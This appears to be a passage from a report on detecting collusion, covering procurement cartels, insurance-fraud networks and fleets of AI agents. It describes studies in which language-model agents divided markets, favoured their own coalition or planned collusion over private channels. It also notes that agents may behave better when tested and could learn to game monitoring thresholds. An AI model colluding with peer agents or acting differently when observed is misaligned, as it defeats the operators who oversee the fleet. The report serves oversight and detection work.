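| Three Swiss cartels | 896 | 646 | 90.5% |
| Turin, Italy | 1,474 | 21,340 | 90.1% |

The Italian result is notable because Turin's auctions differed from the others, awarding contracts to the bidder closest to a calculated average instead of the cheapest. But these accuracy figures come from models trained and tested on samples in which half the groups were colluding. The researchers' conclusion that a flagged firm has a 90% likelihood of belonging to a cartel holds only if about half the groups screened are colluding. In the full Turin data, just 6.5% were. If the model's error rates stayed the same there, it would correctly flag about 1,325 colluding groups and wrongly flag about 2,070 competing ones, so only 39% of its alarms would be right.

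The random splits may also have made the task easier, because a model may be tested on groups that share firms and tenders with those it learned from. For example, firms A, B and C can form one group and firms A, B and D another. An authority looking for a new cartel would not have this overlap.

Models also work less well in countries they weren't trained on. The median coefficient of variation averaged 3.4% for colluding groups in Switzerland and 3.2% for competing groups in Okinawa, so a threshold that worked in one place would fail in the other. Imhof and Wallimann suggest looking for a relative change, such as a fall by half, because collusion reduced the spread of bids in all three countries. In *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging*, Huber and Imhof (2021) trained an image-recognition model on graphs that plot firms' bids against each other. Its accuracy was about 90% when it was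 trained and tested in the same country, either Switzerland or Japan. Accuracy fell to 85% to 86% when they trained it on Japanese data and tested it on Swiss data, and to 79% when they did the reverse.

### A third of all contracts

In the broadest attempt so far, *Public procurement cartels* (2026), Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues collected data on 73 proven cartels from seven European countries. Their data mostly lacked losing bids, so they could not calculate the coefficient of variation or the relative distance. Instead they used the number of bids, the winning price relative to the buyer's estimate, subcontracting, joint bids, how many buyers and markets each firm served, and whether the first digits of prices followed their usual distribution. They labelled the 6,548 contracts that convicted firms won during the cartel as rigged, and the 9,068 that the same firms won afterwards as competitive.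 Some of these labels must be wrong, since a cartel member may also win contracts honestly.

The model learned that very few and very many bids were both warning signs. That makes sense because some cartels tell members not to bid, while others have them submit cover bids. A rule that checked for only one sign would miss the other.

The researchers tested a random forest in three ways.

| Cases used for testing | Accuracy | AUROC | False-positive rate |
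|---|---|---|---|
| Random contracts, including some from cartels used in training | 84% | 0.90 | 11.5% |
| Cartels not used in training | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
| Countries not used in training | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

Accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% when the model was trained and tested on a single cartel. Most earlier studies reported results of this kind. The second row of the table is closest to a competition authority's search for unknown cartels, and there the model ranked contracts only moderately better than chance.

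Fazekas and colleagues then applied the model to about 3.3 million contracts from the same seven countries. About a third of the contracts scored above 64%, and the researchers conclude that the firms that won them may have been colluding. If those firms were colluding, bid rigging would be far more common than the number of convictions suggests.

The flags alone cannot establish this, because they are compatible with very different rates of rigging. The model flagged about 1.1 million of the 3.3 million contracts. If only 2% of the contracts were rigged, or 66,000, at most 6% of the flags would be correct, even if the model caught every rigged contract. If 20% were rigged, up to 60% of the flags could be correct.

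Many of the flags may also be errors. About 41% of the contracts scored above 50%, the usual cut-off. A model that wrongly flags 43% of innocent contracts, as this one did when tested on unfamiliar cartels, would flag about that many in a market with no collusion. The average score was 44%, close to the 42% of contracts that were rigged in the training data, so the model may have carried over that proportion from its training.

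Nobody knows the true share because, as Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge, the proven cartels may differ from those that escaped detection. To estimate the share directly, an authority would have to investigate a random sample of contracts thoroughly, including those that looked innocent, and even then it might miss a careful cartel. Other screens give very different figures. In *On suspicious tracks*, Wallimann and Sticher (2023) applied models trained on three Swiss cartels to 1,818 tenders by the Swiss Federal Railways. They flagged between 2.6% and 10.9% of the tenders, depending on the method and threshold, but they also did not know how many were rigged.

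### Results in the field

The See-Gaster case shows that a screen can lead to a conviction without a tip-off. Economists analysed bids from 2004 to 2010 that the canton of St. Gallen supplied, and in 2013 the Swiss Competition Commission opened an investigation into six firms, mainly because of that analysis. Six months later the commission added two firms that the screen had missed, one because it had not bid for the canton's contracts and the other because it was too small to stand out. In 2016, seven years after the cartel became inactive, the commission fined the firms more than 5 million francs.

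When Wallimann and colleagues later applied the simple rule to tenders from See-Gaster and Graubünden in which every bidder belonged to the cartel, it flagged only a third of them. It also flagged about 10% of competitive tenders. The rule could still detect a cartel that rigs enough tenders. These cartels rigged hundreds of contracts, and the same firms kept appearing in the suspicious ones.

Korea has the longest record of routine screening. Its competition authority's tool, BRIAS (Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System), scores tenders on signs of bid rigging such as a high winning price and a small number of bidders. The CMA's figure for BRIAS is ten cases in eight years. That is a real result, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many tenders BRIAS flagged, how many of those the authority investigated, and how many of the ten cases the authority would have found without it.

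Spain's BRAVA uses machine learning to pick out suspicious bids. Brazil's Cérebro combines statistical tests with searches for similarities between documents, so it can find supposed rivals whose bids share wording even if their prices look normal. Britain withdrew its own earlier screening tool.

### What agents do instead of bidding

Most agents never submit a bid, but many make repeated choices that they are supposed to make independently. The table shows how the tests might apply to these choices.

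| Choice | Sign that agents may not be independent | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Prices move together after allowing for costs | Sellers react to the same public listings |
| Votes or scores | Agents agree more often than the quality of the work explains | They have the same instructions |
| Code approvals | A reviewer is more lenient with one particular author | That author writes better code |
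| Task claims | Agents take turns when they are equally suited to the work | The scheduler favours idle agents |

Prices are the closest match, but even here agents that don't collude may not be guaranteed to pass a safe test. Competitive firms pass the missing-bids test because they try to maximize profit. An agent told to win contracts at a fair price might leave a large gap below the next bid because it did not try to close it, and so fail the test without having colluded. Before relying on such a test, an operator would have to run agents that cannot influence each other and check that they pass.

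Code approvals can be tested for exchangeability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewing agent normally approves 70% of changes of a certain quality, but has approved 38 of 40 such changes from one agent. The chance of at least 38 approvals at the normal rate is about 1 in 10,000. But a fleet of 300 agents has 89,700 possible pairs of reviewer and author, so if each pair had 40 reviews, about nine pairs would have a result this extreme by chance, even if no agents were coordinating.

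An operator can follow up such a result by repeatedly giving the reviewer the same code under another author's name. If the approval rate drops, the name affected the reviewer's decisions, since the code was the same. If the rate does not change, the author may just write good code, although the two agents could also be using a signal hidden in the code.

Unlike prices, votes and approvals have only a few possible outcomes, so measures such as the coefficient of variation are of little use. Aradillas-Lopez and Kosenkova (2022), in *A nonparametric test for cooperation in discrete games*, offer a test for such choices. They compare players whose observable characteristics match and assume that cooperating players pursue a shared goal that treats them all alike. For certain outcomes, swapping the matched players' actions should then give an equally likely outcome. For example, if two matched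 agents cooperate in this sense, "A approves and B rejects" might have to be as common as "B approves and A rejects". A clear imbalance is evidence against this form of cooperation, but balance is not evidence for it, because two similar agents acting independently could produce the same result.

The close-bid test can be adapted to task claims. Suppose agents estimate how long a task will take them, and the lowest estimate wins. When two estimates are almost equal, the winner should be no more likely than the loser to have been idle recently. If winners are more likely to have been idle, the agents may be sharing out the work by adjusting their estimates. The operator would first have to check that the scheduler does not break ties in favour of idle agents, because that would produce the same pattern.

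Sometimes the test needs to examine whether companies, rather than their agents, acted independently. Several sellers may adopt pricing software from the same developer, either independently or as part of an agreement to raise prices. Harrington (2024) proposes a test based on how prices change with the number of adopters. The adopters' average price should rise with their number if the firms coordinated their adoption decisions, but should not depend on it if they decided independently. A marketplace that knew which sellers used which agent could make this comparison without seeing the agents' instructions.

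Conditional independence is the hardest of these ideas to apply to a fleet. The test works for paving firms because their private estimates come from different people. Agents built on the same model may make the same errors on the same tasks, and so fail the test without any contact.

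## Separating collusion from shared models and shared circumstances

Copies of one model tend to act alike because they share knowledge and blind spots, so a test that treats agreement as a sign of collusion may flag nearly every pair of agents in a fleet.

Anthropic saw other examples of this besides the identical branch names. When it asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several of them chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission" in more than one run. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which left everyone worse off. Colluders would have had no reason to plan this, though it would look planned on a chart. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its models.

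### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both know the answer, so researchers usually look at what happens when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but accurate models from different developers did too.

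Two more papers also found that models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they match perfectly. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

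Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran four small models separately on questions about common misconceptions. The error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Correlations like these can mislead a test that assumes independence. If two agents each fail 20% of 1,000 tasks, independent errors would overlap on 40 tasks on average, but positively correlated errors would overlap on more, even without collusion.

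| Relationship between the agents' errors | Tasks that both agents fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 40 |
| Correlation of 0.40 (different models) | 104 |
| Correlation of 0.68 (copies of one model) | 149 |

An independent pair would rarely share more than 60 failures by chance, so the test would flag almost every innocent pair of either kind. Collecting more records would make this worse by strengthening the evidence that the agents are not independent, which is true but does not mean they are colluding.

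Using different models reduces correlated behaviour less than an operator might hope. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), several coding agents wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 81 of 146 pairs of programs in different languages failed in exactly the same cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting their suppliers.

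Correlated errors also change the meaning of a vote. Begin and colleagues estimate how many independent voters a group of *N* agents is worth, given the correlation *ρ* between their errors:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.70, ten agents provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more copies cannot raise this above 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.43. If ten copies of a model all approve a code change, their agreement is equally weak evidence that the code is good and that they conspired.

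### Finding out how much agreement to expect

An operator can measure how often agents agree when they have no contact, and use that rate as the baseline instead of assuming statistical independence. The most direct way is to run a reference fleet of copies of the same model that do similar work but cannot communicate with one another.

The reference fleet has to match the real one closely, because a baseline from last month's model or from different settings could be badly wrong. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes a model's output more random, the error correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44. In one model, further training to favour preferred answers raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

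The operator should also compare the agents with isolated copies that have the same prompt and see the same information. Two purchasing agents may drop a supplier on the same morning because both read that it had gone bankrupt. If isolated copies that read the same news also drop the supplier, the news is enough to explain the agreement. But this comparison can hide collusion if the shared information is the channel. Suppose sellers coordinate through a public price list. Isolated copies that see the same list may choose the same prices, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the sellers had not communicated. The operator therefore needs a second comparison in which the copies cannot see the list.

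An operator can build a baseline from the fleet's own records by shuffling agents across tasks. Suppose agent A reviews code written by agent B. The operator can randomly swap A's decisions with those that other reviewers made on similar code, recalculate B's approval rate, and repeat this 10,000 times. If only 20 shuffles give B an approval rate as high as the real one, a rate that high would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. Assigning reviewers at random from the start is better, because it stops agents from choosing their partners and makes the comparison fairer. Neither method works if the whole fleet is colluding, since the shuffled records would contain the same collusion.

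Finally, the operator can rerun a suspect agent without its peers. The operator restores the agent's saved state from just before a decision, removes messages and files from other agents, and runs the decision many times. If the agent behaves differently, the contact influenced it, though the influence may have been legitimate, such as another agent's warning about a bug. Replacing the suspect peer's message with one from an unrelated agent helps to distinguish collusion from legitimate influence. If the agent behaves the same, it may have acted alone, or it may have saved the plan in its own notes before the restored point.

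Regulators cannot do this with a firm, but they could do something similar with pricing software. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) considers an auditor who can query a pricing algorithm that has stopped learning and map which prices lead to which. In simulated markets, two features of the map were strongly correlated with collusive profits. Many routes passed through a single combination of prices, and many led directly into the prices where the market settled. A language-model agent would be much harder to map because its response can depend on all the text it has been given.

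Test conditions can also mislead. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and that a seller might hide collusion during tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. An agent that notices its peers have disappeared might likewise behave better than usual.

Even a perfect baseline can only distinguish collusion from correlated failure. If isolated copies approve insecure code as often as the suspected agents do, the operator has no evidence of coordination, but the fleet still approves insecure code.

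### A gap of two percentage points

Suppose two agents agree on 90% of their choices. Independent agents choosing between two equally likely options would agree on 50%, so the pair would appear to be colluding after a few dozen choices. But when the operator gives the same choices to isolated copies of the agents, the copies agree on 88%, which leaves only two percentage points to explain.

With 100 choices, this gap amounts to two extra agreements, while chance alone typically moves the count by about three in either direction. To detect a real gap of this size with a false-positive rate of 5% and recall of 80%, the operator needs

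*n* = (1.645 × √(0.88 × 0.12) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10))² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,550 choices

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-positive rate and recall. This calculation assumes the operator knows the 88% almost exactly and decided in advance which pair to test.

| Situation | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| The operator knows the baseline almost exactly | About 1,550 |
| The operator estimates the baseline from an equally large isolated run | About 3,000 from each pair |
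| The operator tests all 44,850 pairs in a fleet of 300 and accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm | About 8,000 from every pair |

The choices also have to be separate. A thousand nearly identical support tickets may tell the operator little more than one ticket would.

Concentrating on hard choices can reduce the number of choices the operator needs to compare. Suppose isolated copies agree on 97.5% of easy choices, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 50% of hard ones, so they agree on 88% overall. If the suspects agree on 60% of the hard choices and behave normally on the rest, they agree on 90% overall. The operator could detect the difference on hard choices with about 150 of them, which it would find among roughly 760 choices of both kinds. It must identify the hard choices using the isolated copies alone, because selecting them based on where the suspects agreed would create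 a gap even if the suspects were innocent.

### Collusion without messages

Tacit collusion leaves no message to find. Courts have struggled with it for the same reason, since American law generally requires an agreement. Hartline and colleagues quote a judge who asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. An operator has more freedom than a court because it can change what its agents see or what it tells them to do.

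The matching prices in Anthropic's pricing game are hard to interpret because every seller had the same wholesale price of 10, so fierce competition would also have produced matching prices, close to 10. It matters how far above 10 the prices settled, but Anthropic does not report this for the game without messages. Copies of one model might also have chosen the same price independently. Rerunning the game without the public listings would show how much of the matching depended on them.

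*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer benchmark. Two agents ran competing firms that each made two products. In every round the agents chose how much to produce, and prices fell as total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. The agents could see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes for themselves, but could not send messages.

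The study replicated an earlier experiment with two firms and two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50, and the product that was cheaper for one firm to make was the more expensive one for the other. The price of each product was 100 minus half the firms' combined output of it. If each firm makes only the product it can make for 40, both firms earn more and customers pay more.

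| | Each firm chooses its own best response | Each firm makes only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm in each round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

Some specialisation is normal here because each firm has a cost advantage in one product, so the researchers measured how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level. They classed a result as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than 2.5 times that level. Severe market division occurred in 50% of 90 runs without any rules. A written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts lowered this only to 44%. When a program monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions, the share fell to 6%.

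These agents did not need to share a model to score highly for collusion. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 4, collusion without rules averaged 3.0 in pairs running on the same model and 3.2 in mixed pairs. However, the agents may not have been responding to each other, since agents that each preferred their cheaper product would divide the market in the same way. Pairing each agent with a scripted rival that always produced the competitive quantity would test this, because an agent that still dropped its costlier product would not be cooperating with anyone. The success of the fines is also hard to judge, because the fines depended on some of the same measures that the researchers used to score collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

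*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to prices. A simulated regulator imposed penalties mainly while prices stayed above the competitive level, and the penalties faded as prices returned to it.

### Asking what an agent gave up

Regret is how much better an agent could have done at its stated goal by acting differently. Suppose an agent buys a product for 10 and sells 100 units at 15, for a profit of 500. At 14 it would have sold 140 units and earned 560, so its regret is 60. A seller that competes should notice this and cut its price. If it keeps giving up the extra profit, it may be relying on its rivals to keep their prices high too. The missing-bids test for procurement cartels uses similar reasoning.

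Testing whether each seller responds well to its own market avoids the problem of shared models, because a seller can pass whatever its rivals do, even if they behave the same way. Hartline and colleagues argue that a fair test must allow prices to move together. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more during the week because they all know that demand is higher.

The choice of comparison matters. A simple version asks whether the seller would have earned more by charging one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues use a stricter version called calibrated regret:

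calibrated regret = the largest possible average of [profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price]

A replacement rule, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66", swaps each price for another wherever it occurred. The auditor looks for the rule that would have earned the most.

Hartline and colleagues give an example in which two sellers agree to charge 0.66, although competition would have brought their prices down to about 0.50 and 0.55. One of them can recognise customers who won't pay much, and offers them 0.30. No single fixed price would have earned this seller more, because the seller would have lost the benefit of charging the two kinds of customer different prices, so it passes the simple test. But it would have earned more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping the low price, so it fails the stricter test.

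The auditor has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. In the 2024 method, the seller's algorithm occasionally tries every price at random and records the probability of each. If it tries a price 5% of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price 20 times to make up for the rounds in which it wasn't tried. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the need to try every price. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the records, and the seller passes if even that is low. This clears more honest sellers, such as a shop that never charges a round number. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also favours this kind of legal requirement, because regulators could enforce it without seeing the source code.

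A seller can still pass the audit by overstating its costs. If the seller in the earlier example claimed to pay 13 for its product instead of 10, its profit would appear to be 200 at a price of 15 and only 140 at 14, so the high price would look sensible. When Hartline and colleagues tested pricing algorithms that had learned to charge too much, the algorithms failed the audit if it allowed only a narrow range of costs but passed if it allowed a wide one. An operator has an advantage over a regulator here because it usually knows the costs it gave its own agents.

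Some collusion also produces no extra regret. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a profitable scheme in which each seller's prices, viewed alone, have the same distribution as in an honest market. For example, two shops might each hold a sale in half of all weeks, as they would anyway, but choose the same weeks so that neither undercuts the other. Neither tests of price levels nor regret tests can distinguish this from honest pricing. The same pattern can arise without a conspiracy when sellers lawfully share software. The paper therefore proposes asking how many independent decision-makers a market contains, a question that public data can help answer.

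### Regret in a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied regret to agents that are supposed to cooperate. Its simulated teams divide software tasks, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. Each task has an explicit score, so the researchers can measure how far the team fell short of the best joint outcome.

The team's total loss can miss agents that quietly favour themselves. In the hospital simulation, the researchers told some agents to do this without harming the overall result. When the group included the agent that controlled supplies, the team's loss stayed about the same as for an honest team. The researchers therefore also calculated the suspected group's advantage:

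coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the group's members

Here an agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own action. If each agent outside the coalition could have gained 5 points and each coalition member only 1, the coalition advantage is 4.

The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and repeated this with 19 models. An AI judge scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The channel raised the average collusion score by 0.51 but produced no detectable gain in coalition advantage. The estimated gain was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the test could have missed a real effect. The researchers did find a gain in a longer test of GPT-4.1 mini, but they had picked that model because it stood out in the first test.

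Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents write messages planning to collude but often don't carry out the plan. Some of what the judge detected may have been ordinary teamwork. In one message that the researchers give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells another which task it is taking so that they don't duplicate work. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and the experiment could not fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

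### Incompetence also produces regret

An agent that sets prices badly or picks the wrong task will have high regret even if it acts alone. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller may fail their audit without having colluded, but they argue that a regulator can reasonably require every seller to pass because algorithms with low calibrated regret already exist. This is a good argument for a rule about pricing software, but it does not make failing the audit evidence of collusion. It is also less persuasive for agents that review code or allocate hospital beds, because no ready-made algorithm guarantees low regret in those tasks.

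Rerunning an agent without its peers can help an operator distinguish collusion from incompetence. An incompetent agent should do about as badly alone, while a colluder has less reason to sacrifice its own goal once its partner is gone. Random errors also should not keep benefiting the same partner, so a coalition advantage that persists across many tasks is more suspicious than a large loss shared by everyone.

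Agents that try to collude can also look innocent because they do it badly. In the software task, agents running on the model Kimi K2 tried to collude but gained little. They still gained little when Nakamura and colleagues let them choose their tasks before anyone else, even though better options were available. A more capable model might carry out the same plan successfully, although in the unprompted tests larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones.

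The researchers also knew which agents belonged to the suspected group, because they had created it. An operator with 300 agents would have to find the group before it could calculate the group's advantage.

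## Tracing suspicion through links, as insurers do with claims

An operator that knows one member of a colluding group can look for the others by following that agent's connections. Motor insurers do this with fraudulent claims, because members of a fraud ring often reappear in later claims. A ring may include police officers and insurance workers, as Šubelj, Furlan and Bajec note in *An expert system for detecting automobile insurance fraud using social network analysis* (2011).

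### Claims and the parties they share

Later studies have built on the approach in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020), which turned an insurer's records into a two-sided network, with claims on one side and parties on the other. The parties are policyholders, brokers who sell the policies, experts who assess the damage, and garages that repair the cars. Each claim is linked to every party involved in it, so two claims are connected only if they have a party in common. The network contained a couple of million claims, with an average of 3.8 parties each.

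Staged accidents show up in such a network as repeated links. As Tumminello, Consiglio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Insurance Fraud Detection*, people do not choose whom they crash with. Italy's national claims archive held about 16 million accidents in early 2018. If accidents paired people at random, a driver with five accidents and a driver with four would have less than one chance in a billion billion of sharing three. The real chance is higher for people who use the same roads, but three shared accidents would still be hard to explain as coincidence. Tumminello and colleagues use this reasoning to find suspicious pairs without knowing of any earlier fraud. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues instead start from frauds the insurer has already confirmed.

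### Do fraudulent claims cluster?

Following links from a known fraud is useful only if fraudulent claims are tied to each other more often than chance would produce. This tendency is called homophily. Campo and Antonio (2024), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, measure it with two ratios:

dyadicity = links between two fraudulent claims ÷ number expected by chance

heterophilicity = links between a fraudulent claim and another claim ÷ number expected by chance

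Suppose 10 of 100 claims are fraudulent and 4% of all pairs of claims share a party. Of the 45 pairs of fraudulent claims, an average of 1.8 would be linked by chance. If 9 are linked, the dyadicity is 9/1.8, or 5. Of the 900 pairs of one fraudulent and one legitimate claim, an average of 36 would be linked by chance. If only 18 are linked, the heterophilicity is 18/36, or 0.5. A network shows homophily when its dyadicity is above 1 and its heterophilicity is below 1.

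Óskarsdóttir and colleagues looked for the same tendency in pairs of investigated claims that had two parties in common. Both claims were fraudulent in 35% of these pairs, both were honest in 36%, and one was fraudulent and the other honest in 29%. If the labels had been assigned at random, about half the pairs would have been mixed. When both shared parties were people rather than companies, both claims were fraudulent in 71% of pairs.

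The effect fades quickly with distance. Among claims that shared a party with a fraudulent claim, 0.27% were known frauds, compared with 0.15% of those that shared a party with a claim investigators had cleared. One link further away, the figures were 0.089% and 0.088%. The insurer may have created some of the clustering. One of its rules flagged claims that shared a party with a known fraud, so its investigators were more likely to find frauds near earlier ones.

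### How BiRank spreads a score

To turn these links into a score for each claim, Óskarsdóttir and colleagues used BiRank, an algorithm that He, Gao and colleagues introduced in *BiRank* (2017). It extends PageRank, which was developed to rank web pages, to two-sided networks. A claim scores highly if its parties do, and a party scores highly if its claims do. The algorithm repeats two updates until the scores settle:

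party's score = sum over its claims of [claim's score ÷ √(*d*<sub>c</sub> × *d*<sub>p</sub>)]

claim's score = *α* × sum over its parties of [party's score ÷ √(*d*<sub>c</sub> × *d*<sub>p</sub>)] + (1 − *α*) × starting value

Here *d*<sub>c</sub> is the number of parties linked to the claim and *d*<sub>p</sub> is the number of claims linked to the party. Dividing by the square root normalises the links, weakening those through parties with many claims. The starting vector lists each claim's starting value, which is 1 for a known fraud and 0 for any other claim. The damping factor *α*, usually 0.85, sets how much of a claim's score comes from its connections. If *α* were 0, only the known frauds would score above 0, and suspicion spreads further as *α* approaches 1.

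Suppose claim A is a known fraud. Claims A and B used the same garage, and claims B and C came through the same broker. The garage and the broker are each linked to two claims. Claim B is linked to two parties, and A and C are linked to one each. The divisor is therefore √2, or about 1.41, for A's link and C's link, and 2 for both of B's links.

In the first round, the garage scores 1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.707, and the broker scores 0 because neither of its claims has a score yet. Claim A then scores 0.85 × 0.707 ÷ 1.41 + 0.15 = 0.575, claim B scores 0.85 × 0.707 ÷ 2 = 0.301, and claim C stays at 0.

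In the second round, the garage scores 0.575 ÷ 1.41 + 0.301 ÷ 2 = 0.557, and the broker scores 0.301 ÷ 2 = 0.150. Suspicion now reaches C, which scores 0.85 × 0.150 ÷ 1.41 = 0.090.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A (known fraud) | 1 | 0.575 | 0.485 | 0.418 |
| Garage | – | 0.707 | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Claim B | 0 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Broker | – | 0 | 0.150 | 0.261 |
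| Claim C | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.157 |

Claim B's score of 0.301 means only that B is closer to a known fraud than C is. These scores are not probabilities, so 0.301 does not mean a 30% chance of fraud. If the garage had handled 100 claims instead of two, B's score in the first round would have been 0.006.

### How much the links improve detection

Óskarsdóttir and colleagues tested the method on a network built from six years of claims across several kinds of insurance. They used only the known frauds from the first five years as starting values, then tried to predict fraud among motor claims from the final year. The claim features were standard ones, such as the amount claimed, the policyholder's age and the delay before reporting. The researchers tested two groups of network features separately. One group contained the BiRank scores of the claim, its parties and the neighbouring claims. The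 other described the neighbourhood, including its size and its share of known frauds.

| Features | AUROC | Frauds in the top-scoring tenth, compared with a random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Claim features | 0.66 | 2.1 times as many |
| BiRank scores | 0.66 | 2.8 times as many |
| Neighbourhood features | 0.72 | 3.3 times as many |
| All three groups | 0.79 | 3.8 times as many |

The combined model was clearly the best, but it would still raise many false alarms. Known frauds made up 1.8% of the claims in this test, or 180 in a batch of 10,000. The 1,000 claims it scored highest would include about 69 of those frauds, compared with about 38 for a model using claim features alone. In the insurer's full records, known frauds were under 0.5% of claims, so if the combined model beat random selection by the same factor, fewer than 2 in 100 flagged claims would be known frauds. Some of the others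 could be undiscovered frauds.

*Evaluating Generalisability, Limitations, and Adaptations in Social Network Analytics-Based Insurance Fraud Detection* (Schrijver, 2024) repeated the work on another insurer's data. The fraudulent claims again appeared to cluster, and network features again improved detection. Giving recent frauds more weight and adding links for shared resources brought little further benefit.

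A more recent test produced smaller gains. In *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection*, Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025) used data from Allianz on people and companies that lied to obtain cover or a lower premium. Their network linked about 1.6 million Belgian companies to a similar number of administrators, such as directors. They compared a standard decision-tree model with a version that could also use the characteristics of neighbours in the network, then repeated the comparison on a public dataset of healthcare providers. The last two columns of the table give the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

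| Who was screened | AUROC without links | AUROC with links | Average precision without links | Average precision with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Administrators | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Healthcare providers | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Links helped most with administrators, about whom the insurer knew only gender and age group. They were almost useless for healthcare providers, because four simple facts about each provider's claims were already enough to detect most of the fraud. More complicated methods did not necessarily help, since all three neural networks that Vandervorst and colleagues tried on the companies had a lower AUROC than the tree model without links.

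These results don't directly test BiRank, because the model did not use earlier frauds among a company's neighbours. Precision for companies was high partly because more than half of the investigated companies in the test data were fraudulent. Known frauds made up about 0.3% of all companies in the network.

### Labels exist only where someone looked

In the data that Óskarsdóttir and colleagues used, investigators examined fewer than 1% of claims each year. A model trained on their findings may learn what makes investigators suspicious instead of what makes a claim fraudulent. The researchers checked for this by training a second model to predict which claims had been investigated. Calling the police to the accident made an investigation more likely but did not help to predict fraud. Policyholders who had often been at fault were less likely to be investigated, other things being equal,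 but more likely to have committed fraud.

No one can tell from real records how many frauds investigators missed, so Campo and Antonio built a simulator in which every fraud is known. They generated 100 sets of about 108,000 claims, with roughly 2,175 frauds in each. Simple rules, such as flagging a second claim within a year, selected about 9% of claims for investigation. The simulated investigators judged these claims correctly 99% of the time.

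On average, the investigators labelled 284 claims as fraudulent. They examined some 9,240 honest claims and misjudged 1% of them, so about 92 of these labels would be wrong. The other 192 or so were correct, but they covered only 9% of all frauds. BiRank would treat all 284 labels as certain, so it would also spread suspicion from innocent claimants to their neighbours.

A model with network features still detected fraud among the claims that nobody had investigated, while a model with only claim features did little better than chance at picking out the riskiest tenth. However, the test was easy because it offered two advantages that a real insurer lacks. Fraud was about as common among the investigated claims as among the rest, so the labels were close to a random sample. The model also used the same features that the simulator had used to decide which claims were fraudulent.

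### Busy garages and unknown rings

A garage that repairs thousands of cars will handle some fraudulent claims even if it is honest. In one part of the network that Óskarsdóttir and colleagues describe, a garage had 501 claims, of which six were known to be fraudulent, four were known to be honest and the rest were unlabelled. The busiest expert had nearly 126,000 claims, so an investigator learns almost nothing from finding that someone shares that expert with a fraudster.

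BiRank's normalisation solves only part of this problem. If two garages have the same share of known frauds but one has 100 times as many claims, the larger garage scores about ten times as high in the first round. The score it passes to each claim is no larger, because the algorithm adjusts for the garage's size again. But the fraud model also used the highest score among a claim's parties, which a large garage can raise. The model could partly correct for this because its inputs also included the number of other claims those parties had.

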